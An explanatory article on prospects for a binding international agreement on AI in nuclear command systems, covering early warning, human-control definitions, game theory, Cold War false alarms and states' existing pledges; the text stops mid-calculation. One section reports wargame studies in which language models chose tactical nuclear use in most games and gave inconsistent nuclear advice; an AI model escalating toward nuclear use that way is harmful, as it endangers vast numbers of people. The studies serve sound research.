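# Can a binding international agreement govern AI in nuclear weapon systems while the great powers are rivals?

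## What would an agreement have to cover?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each has a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, made up of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links it uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. Several are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into parts of these systems, mainly as software that sorts data or helps officers assess a threat. No treaty governs how they do this. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found no governance framework devoted to the subject. The UN General Assembly has since passed a non-binding resolution on it, number 80/23.

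Whether a binding agreement could fill that gap depends first on what the parties would be agreeing about, and on who they would be. SIPRI's 2025 yearbook gives these estimates of warheads for January 2025:

| State | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 5,459 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,177 |
| China | 600 | 600 |
| France | 290 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
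| India | 180 | 180 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 50 |

The first five are the P5, the nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The numbers are outsiders' estimates, and Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, counts launchers instead, and puts Russia and the United States at fewer than 800 strategic launchers each, China at about 550 including silos that are still empty, and France and Britain at about 96 together. By that count, China is already much closer to the two largest powers than its warhead numbers suggest.

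### From sensor to launch

The American system is the clearest example because it is the best documented. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from a US think tank, lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and managing them (training, deployment, upkeep). More than 250 components perform these functions, many of them decades old. Together they must ensure that the weapons always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise, two requirements that are in tension.

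An agreement would first have to cover *early warning*. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the warning that reaches the president draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. AI could help by distinguishing a launch from a decoy or an odd reflection faster than an analyst can. It is harder to establish how far states have gone. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that numerous nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, but that nobody has yet tied it directly to the new warning networks of China or India. The Federation of American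 Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States already uses AI in some nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) components and to maintain its warhead stockpile.

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study by a former Pentagon space adviser, points out that the US military is fielding new constellations of cheaper sensors that may feed the warning system without having gone through nuclear certification. The Pentagon keeps its rules for certifying NC3 equipment secret, so an outsider cannot tell what standard an algorithm that merges these sensors' data would have to meet.

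The next stage is *threat assessment*. Officers may have 15 to 30 minutes if an attack comes from another continent, and only a few if it comes from a nearby submarine. In that time they hold a series of scripted conference calls. They weigh the sensor data on the initial call, bring in the president and confirm what is coming on a missile attack conference, and oversee the orders on the last call. In 1979 a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack onto American warning screens, and officers held the initial call but went no further. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, which would leave time for longer calls with more people on them. Other specialists he cites fear that an automated aid at this stage would make a miscalculation more likely. Both could be right about different software, so a flat ban on AI in warning systems might also exclude software that helps.

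*Advice to the leader* consists of strike options. Planners prepare most of them years ahead, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, can adapt them during a crisis. AI could rank these options or generate new ones, but there is no public evidence that it does. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission, for analysing and interpreting large streams of data. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, warns that a president with minutes to act could receive a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms, which he says some AI advocates want. Training an AI to produce such a menu would be difficult because there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from.

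In the United States, the *decision* belongs to the president alone, who proves his identity with codes on a card and picks a strike option. In India, a political council must authorise use, and a separate executive council advises it. No nuclear-armed state has announced that software may make this decision.

*Transmission* turns the choice into a short encrypted message, which goes out at once over satellites, radio and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines. AI could route messages around jamming or spot an intruder on the network. Hays expects the next generation of American communications satellites, due in the 2030s, to lay the foundation for this. The danger is that an order could be corrupted or forged.

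*Delivery* systems include missiles, bombers and submarines. AI can improve their guidance, and in principle it could steer a nuclear weapon with no crew aboard. The usual example is Russia's Poseidon, reportedly a nuclear-armed underwater drone, but Su and colleagues judge that no autonomous nuclear weapon system is in operation yet.

Other countries' systems do not fit neatly into this sequence. In Chinese usage, NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, while in American usage it covers the whole infrastructure. An agreement that banned or permitted things "in NC3" without defining the term would therefore cover different parts of the system in each country.

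### Launch on warning

How much this matters depends on how fast a leader has to decide. Under launch on warning, a state can fire its missiles on evidence of an incoming attack, before warheads land. This lets it use missiles in fixed silos that might not survive a first strike, but it relies on the evidence being correct.

The United States is deliberately vague about when it would retaliate against a nuclear attack. Hays says that American plans contain elements of three options: launching once sensors confirm a large attack, waiting for the first detonations, or riding out the whole strike before responding. He uses "launch under attack" for the second option, but according to Su and colleagues, the US government tends to use the phrase for launching before any detonation. Negotiators who agreed to restrict "launch under attack" might therefore mean different things by it.

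Outside analysts describe Russia's posture in similar terms. American officials say that China may be moving towards launch on warning and cite its new silos, though silos alone are weak evidence of a plan to fire early. A retired officer of China's missile force wrote in 2020 that the country could retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. Decision times are even shorter in South Asia. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said after the fighting of May 2025 that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time to deliberate, so a state that expects to face the same problem again has an obvious reason to hand more of the assessment to machines.

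### Perimeter

The Soviet Union partly automated the launch itself. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West, entered service in 1985. It was built out of fear that an American strike would kill the leadership in Moscow before anyone could order retaliation. The journalist David Hoffman reconstructed how it worked in *The Dead Hand* (2009), largely from the accounts of people who had worked on Soviet weapons. By his account, senior commanders would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would then watch for the flash, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system would check whether its links to the military leadership still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. If they decided to launch, command rockets would fly across the country and broadcast the launch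 order to the remaining missiles.

Accounts differ on whether the system can launch without those officers. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a version without people but took it no further. Some former Soviet officials have described a system that could fire by itself, and no public document confirms which account is right. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but Russia has not disclosed what the present version automates. In a 2024 interview that Su and colleagues quote, Karakaev called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical" because the technology was not yet fully studied. That is reassuring for the near term but less so for the next decade, because the technology may be better understood by then.

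The United States also had rockets, from the early 1960s, that could broadcast launch codes if other links failed. The unusual part of Perimeter was the logic that came before the rocket launch. Even in Hoffman's account, where people take the last step, sensors and switches determine when a junior crew acquires the power to start a nuclear exchange. The ordinary meaning of "decided" leaves it unclear whether a machine has then decided anything, so a treaty would have to settle that question.

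### What human control means

The usual remedy is human control, the requirement that people, not a machine, decide on nuclear use. Specialists distinguish several forms. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot proceed until a person acts. With a human *on the loop*, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. *Meaningful* human control adds that the person must understand enough, and have enough time, to make a real choice. The US military prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional weapons, partly because nobody steers most modern weapons continuously from launch to impact. This is especially true of a ballistic missile, which no one can recall, so any human control over it must come before launch.

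An agreement would also have to specify what humans must control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review is broader, requiring a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Biden–Xi wording does not cover a program that discards most of the sensor data before any officer sees it. The American wording might, since the program helps to inform the decision, but that depends on which actions count as critical, and no government has published a list.

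A person can also be in the loop and contribute very little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically, and sometimes to mistake it for one's own judgement. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that AI systems often present wrong answers confidently, which makes the tendency worse. Researchers have documented automation bias in settings such as aviation. We can only guess how strongly it would affect a president or a missile-warning crew, since nobody can run that experiment under real conditions. The best-known case is a counterexample. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be an error. But one sceptical officer with an immature system is weak evidence of how crews would behave after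 ten years of watching a better system be correct.

### Three things a rule could govern

The term "AI in nuclear weapons" combines three things that a treaty could regulate separately. In a *machine launch*, software decides to use a nuclear weapon. *Decision support* is software that filters data, assesses threats or proposes options while a person still decides. *Non-nuclear AI that threatens nuclear forces* covers drones, submarine-hunting sensors, conventional missiles and cyberattacks that could find, blind or destroy another state's deterrent.

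Even if all nine nuclear-armed states ratified a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons and fully complied with it, a warning program could still report a false attack with 98 per cent confidence, and a planning program could still rank one option first. A president with six minutes left could approve that option without breaking the treaty, because a human made the decision. The ban also would not stop a rival from using software to track mobile missile launchers from orbit.

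Non-nuclear attacks have already struck nuclear-related systems or sites near them. Su and colleagues report that Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. The claim that AI guided those missiles comes from a commentary by a Pakistani research institute, so it deserves some caution, but the choice of target would have been alarming even without AI. An agreement confined to nuclear-armed states would not have applied to Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons.

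The three also affect one another. A government that fears its missiles would not survive an attack has reason to adopt launch on warning. That policy leaves less time to decide, which makes decision support more useful. A ban on machine launch does not reduce any of this pressure, which falls on the people the ban is meant to keep in charge.

A narrow ban would still have some value. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable near-term goal because no state seems to have such a system to give up. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and the same seems true of this ban. Wider rules raise other problems besides the difficulty of inspecting software. Rules on decision support would cover programs that might prevent a false alarm, and rules on non-nuclear AI would cover much of what modern armies now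 use. The line between nuclear and conventional systems is also already blurred. According to Hays, the hardened American satellites that would carry a launch order spend most of their time on conventional traffic.

### Binding, and on whom

States can put any of these rules into instruments of very different legal weight. A treaty binds the states that accept it under international law, whether it is called an agreement, a convention or a protocol, as long as they intended to be bound. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires them to perform it in good faith. If one party commits a serious breach, the others may have grounds to suspend or end the treaty. A party that wants to leave normally has to follow the procedure in the text.

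A political commitment, such as the Biden–Xi statement, is a public promise that creates no legal obligation. Leaders can make one quickly and without a vote in a legislature, but a later president can drop it without notice, and the only consequence is damage to reputation. The UN General Assembly can only make recommendations on disarmament, so its resolutions do not bind even the states that vote for them. They do put governments' positions on record, and over many years these records can contribute to customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

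A treaty can be binding without any means of verification, and states have kept some informal promises for decades. Making an agreement legally binding adds a fixed text, a duty that outlasts the government that signed it, and a recognised way to accuse another state of breaking its word.

The case for a multilateral agreement, one with three or more parties, is that the rivalries between nuclear-armed states overlap. Pakistan plans against India, India against Pakistan and China, China against the United States, and the United States against both China and Russia. A deal between only the United States and China would leave Russia unconstrained, and American generals could cite Russia as the reason to keep a capability that the deal gave up. A multilateral agreement can place all of these states under the same duty and let others join later, including states without nuclear weapons whose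 drones or cyber units could threaten another country's warning radars. But its parties would have to agree on one definition of human control that suits them all, whereas two states could choose one that fits only their own forces.

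## Is a common rule needed, or would restraint by each state suffice?

A government does not need a treaty to keep people in charge of its own nuclear weapons. It can write that rule into its doctrine at any time. Anyone who wants a common rule therefore has to explain why a shared obligation would be safer than each of the nine nuclear-armed states adopting the rule separately.

The usual collective-action argument for a common rule is that states acting separately, each for sensible reasons, can produce a result they all dislike. If a software error set off a nuclear war between two states, people would also die in countries that had no say over the software. A government weighing faster systems against the risk of error has little reason to count those deaths, so it will accept more risk than all the countries together would choose. This part of the argument is weaker here than for pollution,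 because the government that made the error would probably lose its own capital too, and it already counts that loss.

The argument is stronger on a second point: each state's safety depends on the other side's systems. In November 1979, after American computers falsely reported a Soviet attack, Leonid Brezhnev sent President Carter a secret message calling the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". The declassified exchange is in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Pentagon drafted a stiff reply saying that American forces were under reliable control and that Moscow had little to worry about. That may well have been true, but Brezhnev could not check it. The United States depended on Soviet systems too. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet duty officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a US defence official would not rule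 it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

If one state believes its rival can detect, decide and fire more quickly, it has to worry about losing its missiles or its leaders before it can respond. It can protect itself by cutting its own decision time, either by adopting launch on warning or by letting software do more of the assessment. The rival sees this and has the same worry. Both become more likely to start a war by mistake, even though neither wants one. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) trace the remedy to the economist Thomas Schelling, who treated war as a game in which enemies can both gain from the same bargain.

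### A two-state game

A small example shows when such a bargain needs a treaty. Two states each choose either to keep time for human decisions or to automate for speed. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps human decision time | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human decision time** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A automates** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

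Both states do best when both hold back, but A has to choose without knowing what B will do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B keeps human decision time.

- If A keeps human decision time, it expects 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*.
- If A automates, it expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2.

Restraint is at least as good as automation when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. Suppose A puts *p* at 60 per cent. It then expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from automation, so it automates. If B reasons the same way, both end up with 2 because they did not trust each other quite enough, although neither was greedy or foolish.

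Restraint is harder to sustain when more states are involved. If one state's decision to automate is enough to spoil the result for those that hold back, and each state decides independently, then with three states, each needs about 82 per cent confidence in each of the others to be roughly two-thirds confident that both will hold back (0.82 squared is about 0.67). With nine states, the figure rises to about 95 per cent. The first assumption is strict, because Pakistan's choices matter far more to India than to France, but the calculation shows why a promise between two states may not reassure a third.

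If the payoff for automating alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the faster state could hope to disarm the slower one, automating is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2, while restraint is still worth 4*p*. The difference, 2 − *p*, is positive for any probability, so automating is the better choice even for a state that is certain of its rival's restraint. Both states then end up with 2 instead of the 4 they would have had if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call the first version a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

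A treaty would have to do different things in the two games. In the first, it must reassure each side enough to raise its confidence that the other will comply above two-thirds. A public text, agreed definitions and regular exchanges about how each side's systems work might be enough, because a state that expects the others to comply gains by complying too. In the second game, the treaty needs enforcement, because a state gains by automating even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. The payoff from cheating must fall from 5 to below the 4 that mutual restraint provides, so the expected penalty must be more than 1. Violations are hard to detect, and if the other parties had a one-in-four chance of detecting one, their response would have to reduce the cheat's payoff by more than 4, the full value of mutual restraint.

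Which game the nuclear-armed states are playing probably depends on the rule. A state that lets software launch its weapons gains a few minutes but risks the software making a mistake, so a ban on machine launch looks like the first game. Software that makes warning data clearer helps its owner whether or not the rival has it, so a ban on that software would be closer to the second. The game also depends on how dangerous governments believe automation to be, which is why evidence on accidents matters to the case for a treaty. If they thought that automating alone was worth only 2, for example, restraint would be worthwhile for a state that saw an even chance of its rival doing the same, instead of two chances in three.

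### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

The National Security Archive traces the American false alarm of 9 November 1979 to software that simulated a Soviet attack. The software was running as a test at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that operates the warning network, and it got onto the live display by a route that engineers could not reproduce afterwards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, still gives the better-known and more reassuring account, in which a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer.

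Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, described in his memoirs what happened at the White House. A military aide, William Odom, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report the launch of about 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's flying command post had taken off without him.

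This was one of at least five false alarms in the United States in just over eight months. Five weeks earlier, Odom had taken a call about a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon, which also turned out not to exist. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that he wondered what to do with the four or five minutes he thought he had left. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip apparently replaced zeros with 2s in NORAD's routine messages, so Strategic Air Command read that 2 submarine missiles were coming, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The other two false alarms were a minor alert on 28 May and a repeat of the chip fault on 6 June.

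Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter to expect more false alarms. He trusted the "human safeguards", the people who read the data, and saw no chance that they would let a false alarm escalate too far. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less sure. He argues that if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, more nervous officers might have sent the bombers up or done worse. Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst, thought that the safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when planners made launching under attack a standard option and the requirement to wait for confirmation loosened.

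The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at such a tense time, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. The Oko satellites reported one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. He reported a false alarm instead. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have opened a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* explains that the satellites had detected sunlight glinting off cloud tops.

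These cases do not prove that people are better than machines at recognizing false alarms. In 1979 and 1980, people dismissed the alarms because independent sensors detected no attack, and a computer can make that comparison too. Petrov's case is a better argument for people, since he relied on a belief about how an enemy would behave that the satellite system could not apply. But checking took time in every case, and a shorter interval between the warning and the decision would have left less chance to check, whether a person or a machine was doing it.

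### Simulated crises with language models

No comparable record exists for modern AI, so researchers have tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in invented crises. In an early experiment, now mostly of historical interest, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for fictional nations. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five escalated at the start, some of the escalation was sudden and hard to predict, and most of the models occasionally made a violent or even a nuclear move.

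Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, went much further. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and each chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne's program also occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side knew this was unintended. These accidents, which put the opponent in Brezhnev's position in 1979, occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

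At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. A model reached full strategic war three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the accident rule raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

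The result closest to the question of decision time concerns GPT-5.2, which crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, as he acknowledges, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. A deadline in his games is also a final turn after which a losing position becomes permanent, and it does not reduce the time available for each decision. The finding is therefore about the temptation to use weapons before it is too late, which is a real part of nuclear crises, and provides little evidence about haste.

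The design of the games also caused some of the aggression. One of the two national leaders had a risk-tolerant personality, the aggressor was told in some scenarios that its opportunity might not come again, and every game had a winner.

A very different design gave much calmer results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 short scenarios with multiple-choice answers and varied the wording and which country was making the decision. They put every version to eight American and Chinese models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers.

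The two studies' results differ partly because they count different things. Payne counts games, each with about thirty separate choices by the two sides, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. But GPT-5.2 was used in both studies, so the set-up must also explain a good deal of the difference. A headline figure from either study is hard to interpret without the rules of the exercise.

The benchmark's more useful finding is that the models' answers were inconsistent. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43 per cent of the time, although nothing changed between runs except the order of the options. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent. Averaged across the models, nuclear options also made up 31 per cent of the answers when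 North Korea was the state deciding, compared with about 10 per cent when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, since real doctrines differ and some states threaten early nuclear use.

We cannot estimate from either study how likely a real command system is to fail. Software that sorts infrared signals in a warning network has little in common with a chatbot that writes about credibility. A military buyer would also add its own instructions, documents and limits, and Jensen and colleagues expect these to change a model's behaviour. They had no human answers for comparison, and no officer worked with the model in either study, so we do not know whether anybody would have followed the advice. The experiments do show that we cannot assume a commercial model is cautious by default or will give the same advice twice.

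A careful government could act on these findings on its own by testing any software it buys. The findings support a common rule for the narrower reason that a government cannot run the same tests on its rival's software.

### The laureates' demand for a treaty

The best-known call for a treaty came in July 2026 from a meeting of more than 200 people at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome. They included Nobel laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, as well as nuclear weapons specialists and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). They adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration. In it, they declared that the final decision to launch "should never be made by an automated system" and called for "an international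 treaty prohibiting the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" in "nuclear command, control, and launch systems", to ensure "that meaningful human control is maintained".

A ban on "reckless" integration permits every other kind, and no government will describe its own program as reckless. The participants did not define the word, and they repeatedly noted that "meaningful human control" still needed a definition too, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, an account by the scientists' organisation that helped run the meeting. These gaps are not a serious fault in an appeal meant to get governments to start negotiating, but they do mean that the declaration cannot serve as a draft agreement.

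The text is also only partly an argument for collective action. The participants ask states to lengthen decision time and move away from launch on warning. They also want nuclear states to review their forces for weaknesses that an AI could exploit, which a government could do without the agreement of other states.

The laureates had asked for less a year earlier. In July 2025, 13 of them and 40 nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago and issued 13 demands, including human control over any AI-linked chain of decisions about nuclear use. On AI more generally, they wanted states to talk to one another. One of the organisers, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, complained that "every nation is going alone". By 2026 the laureates were demanding a treaty. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, calls the Rome text a useful starting point whose practical value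 will depend on whether governments turn it into rules.

### Is self-interest enough?

Some people doubt that governments need a treaty to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. They argue that a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gives up the greatest power of the office, and that if the machine is wrong, retaliation could destroy the leader's own country. On this view, each state will keep people in charge out of self-interest, and a treaty would only commit governments to what they would do anyway.

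There is a fair amount of evidence that states restrain themselves on their own. By the count Jensen and colleagues use, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control, and no treaty required them to say so. Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter that needed no people but did not pursue it. Even Lowther and McGiffin, who argue for more automation in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), say that American leaders historically kept a human in the loop because a system failure would have had such dramatic consequences.

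In the game, this view implies that a state does better by keeping human decision time even when its rival has automated, so the 0 in the table should be higher than the 2. If that is right, no state needs reassurance. But Perimeter only partly supports this view. Soviet leaders kept people at the last step, but self-interest also led them to automate the earlier steps, because they feared for their own survival. Self-interest gives a leader reason to keep control only while he expects to live long enough to use it.

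Self-interest also protects the final decision much better than the steps that lead up to it, since a president gives up no authority when software filters more of the data. And other states can't see a government's selfish reasons for restraint. Carter's officials knew that they had good grounds to be careful in 1979, but this did not reassure Brezhnev.

### The argument for an automated response

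Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, reject the assumption that human decision time is always worth protecting, and argue that the United States is losing that time anyway. A land-based Soviet missile took about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. If an enemy comes to believe it can strike before the president responds, deterrence has failed.

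They consider three conventional solutions: building forces that can absorb a first strike, striking first on intelligence that an attack is coming, or putting the enemy under the same time pressure until it agrees to negotiate. All three have drawbacks, so they suggest a fourth, an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. Retaliation would then be certain, so a rational enemy would not attack. They concede that AI fails often and that it has no series of past nuclear wars to learn from.

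Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in War on the Rocks, described the proposed system in detail. A new president would meet with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each of a range of attacks. In manual mode the system would only remind him of his choice. In a crisis he could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy he had done so. Several algorithms of different design would have to produce the same result at each step, or a person would step in. There is some merit in the complaint behind the proposal, which is that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would first face the decision under extreme pressure. Payne also cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility precisely because they leave humans less control.

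*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), the most direct reply to the first article, appeared within a month of it and argues that the threat has changed less than Lowther and McGiffin think. Over a long distance a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines have threatened Washington for decades. American missile submarines are always at sea, so an enemy that killed the president would still risk retaliation from them. O'Brien also doubts that software could cope with the data. A program that plays the board game Go always knows where the pieces are, but in a nuclear conflict an enemy will feed false information to sensors before the crisis and attack the sensors once fighting starts.

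The rule that several algorithms must agree would help against some errors but not others. In 1979 the simulated attack was already on the live display. Algorithms that took their data from that source could all have agreed on the wrong answer, unless some used separate sensors.

The system would also have to be reliable to be worth having. If it halved the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it would have to fire by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. With one serious false alarm a year, it would have to reject at least 1,999 out of every 2,000, and the United States once had five in eight months. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that the system would be on automatic only during a crisis, but O'Brien expects the data to be at their worst then.

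Their article also contains an unintended argument for a broad agreement. They dismiss the option of pressing an enemy into arms control partly because it fails if a single nuclear power, such as China, stays out.

O'Brien would rather spend money on mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Such measures change the payoffs in the first game. Suppose they raise the payoff for holding back while a rival automates from 0 to 1. Holding back is then at least as good as automating if the probability *p* that the rival also holds back is at least 1/2, because then 3*p* + 1 ≥ *p* + 2. If they raise that payoff to 2, the state loses nothing by holding back, whatever the rival does. The United States, with submarines always at sea, may already be close to that position. Pakistan, which may have only seconds to judge an incoming Indian missile,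 is far from it, so its restraint depends much more on what it expects from India.

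## What have the nuclear-armed states already promised?

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep people in charge of nuclear use: the United States, Britain, France, China and India. None of these promises is binding under international law. Only one, an American statute, has the force of domestic law, and Congress can repeal it without another government's consent. Some of the promises reserve only the final decision for people, while the broadest also covers every important step before and after it.

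| Date | Who | What they promised or asked for | Form | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | The P5 | National measures against unauthorised or unintended use; no mention of AI | Joint statement | Political commitment |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control of all critical actions that inform or execute a decision on nuclear use | Joint paper for a treaty conference | Political commitment |
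| November 2024 | United States, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each side's written account of a meeting | Political commitment |
| December 2024 | US Congress and president | No weakening of nuclear safeguards through AI; human action in carrying out the president's orders | Statute | US domestic law |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, with no nuclear-armed state in favour | Human control and oversight of NC3 | Resolution | Recommendation |
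| October 2026 | India | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons | Speech at the UN | Political commitment |
| November 2026 | United States, China | Human involvement in major military actions | One US cabinet member's spoken account | At most a political commitment |

### The statements of 2022

In January 2022 the leaders of the P5 jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Russian version, TASS's *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны*, does not mention AI, but in it each of the five states that it intends to maintain and strengthen its national measures against the unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A launch set off by faulty software would be an unintended use, so the commitment covers that case in principle. However, each government chooses its own measures and need not tell the others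 what they are.

The five leaders also said they would look for diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontation. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Russia may still have meant what it said about accidents, since it has its own reasons to prevent them, but a rival would be unwise to rely on the document for its security.

That July, the United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise about human control, in a paper submitted to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This is the broadest commitment any nuclear-armed state has made on human control, since "informing" covers the sensors and the software that sorts their data, and "executing" covers the transmission of the order. The three governments did not define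 "critical", and they described the promise as long-standing policy, so by their own account they gave nothing up. In a policy paper on military AI the same year, Britain separately promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. That phrase applies more clearly to a prime minister's decision than to a radar crew's work.

In February 2023 the United States published a draft political declaration on military AI that contained almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons as the July 2022 text. It removed that sentence before opening the final version for other governments to endorse in November, so the states that endorsed the declaration promised nothing about nuclear command.

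### Biden and Xi in Lima

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no joint document, but each government included the sentence in its published account of the meeting, so neither can easily dispute the wording. Because rivals made this promise to each other, it carries more diplomatic weight than the three allies' 2022 paper. It is also much narrower, since it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

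The two-state game shows how far a sentence like this could reassure a rival. State A put the chance that B would keep human decision time at 60 per cent, and it needed two-thirds before its own restraint was worthwhile. Suppose B now promises to keep humans in control. A government that means it will always make the promise. A government that secretly plans to automate will make it too with some probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, A's new estimate of B's restraint is

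0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*q*).

- If every government that plans to automate would make the promise anyway, *q* is 1 and the estimate stays at 60 per cent.
- If nine in ten would, it rises to 62.5 per cent, which is still too low.
- If three in four would, it reaches two-thirds, and A can hold back.

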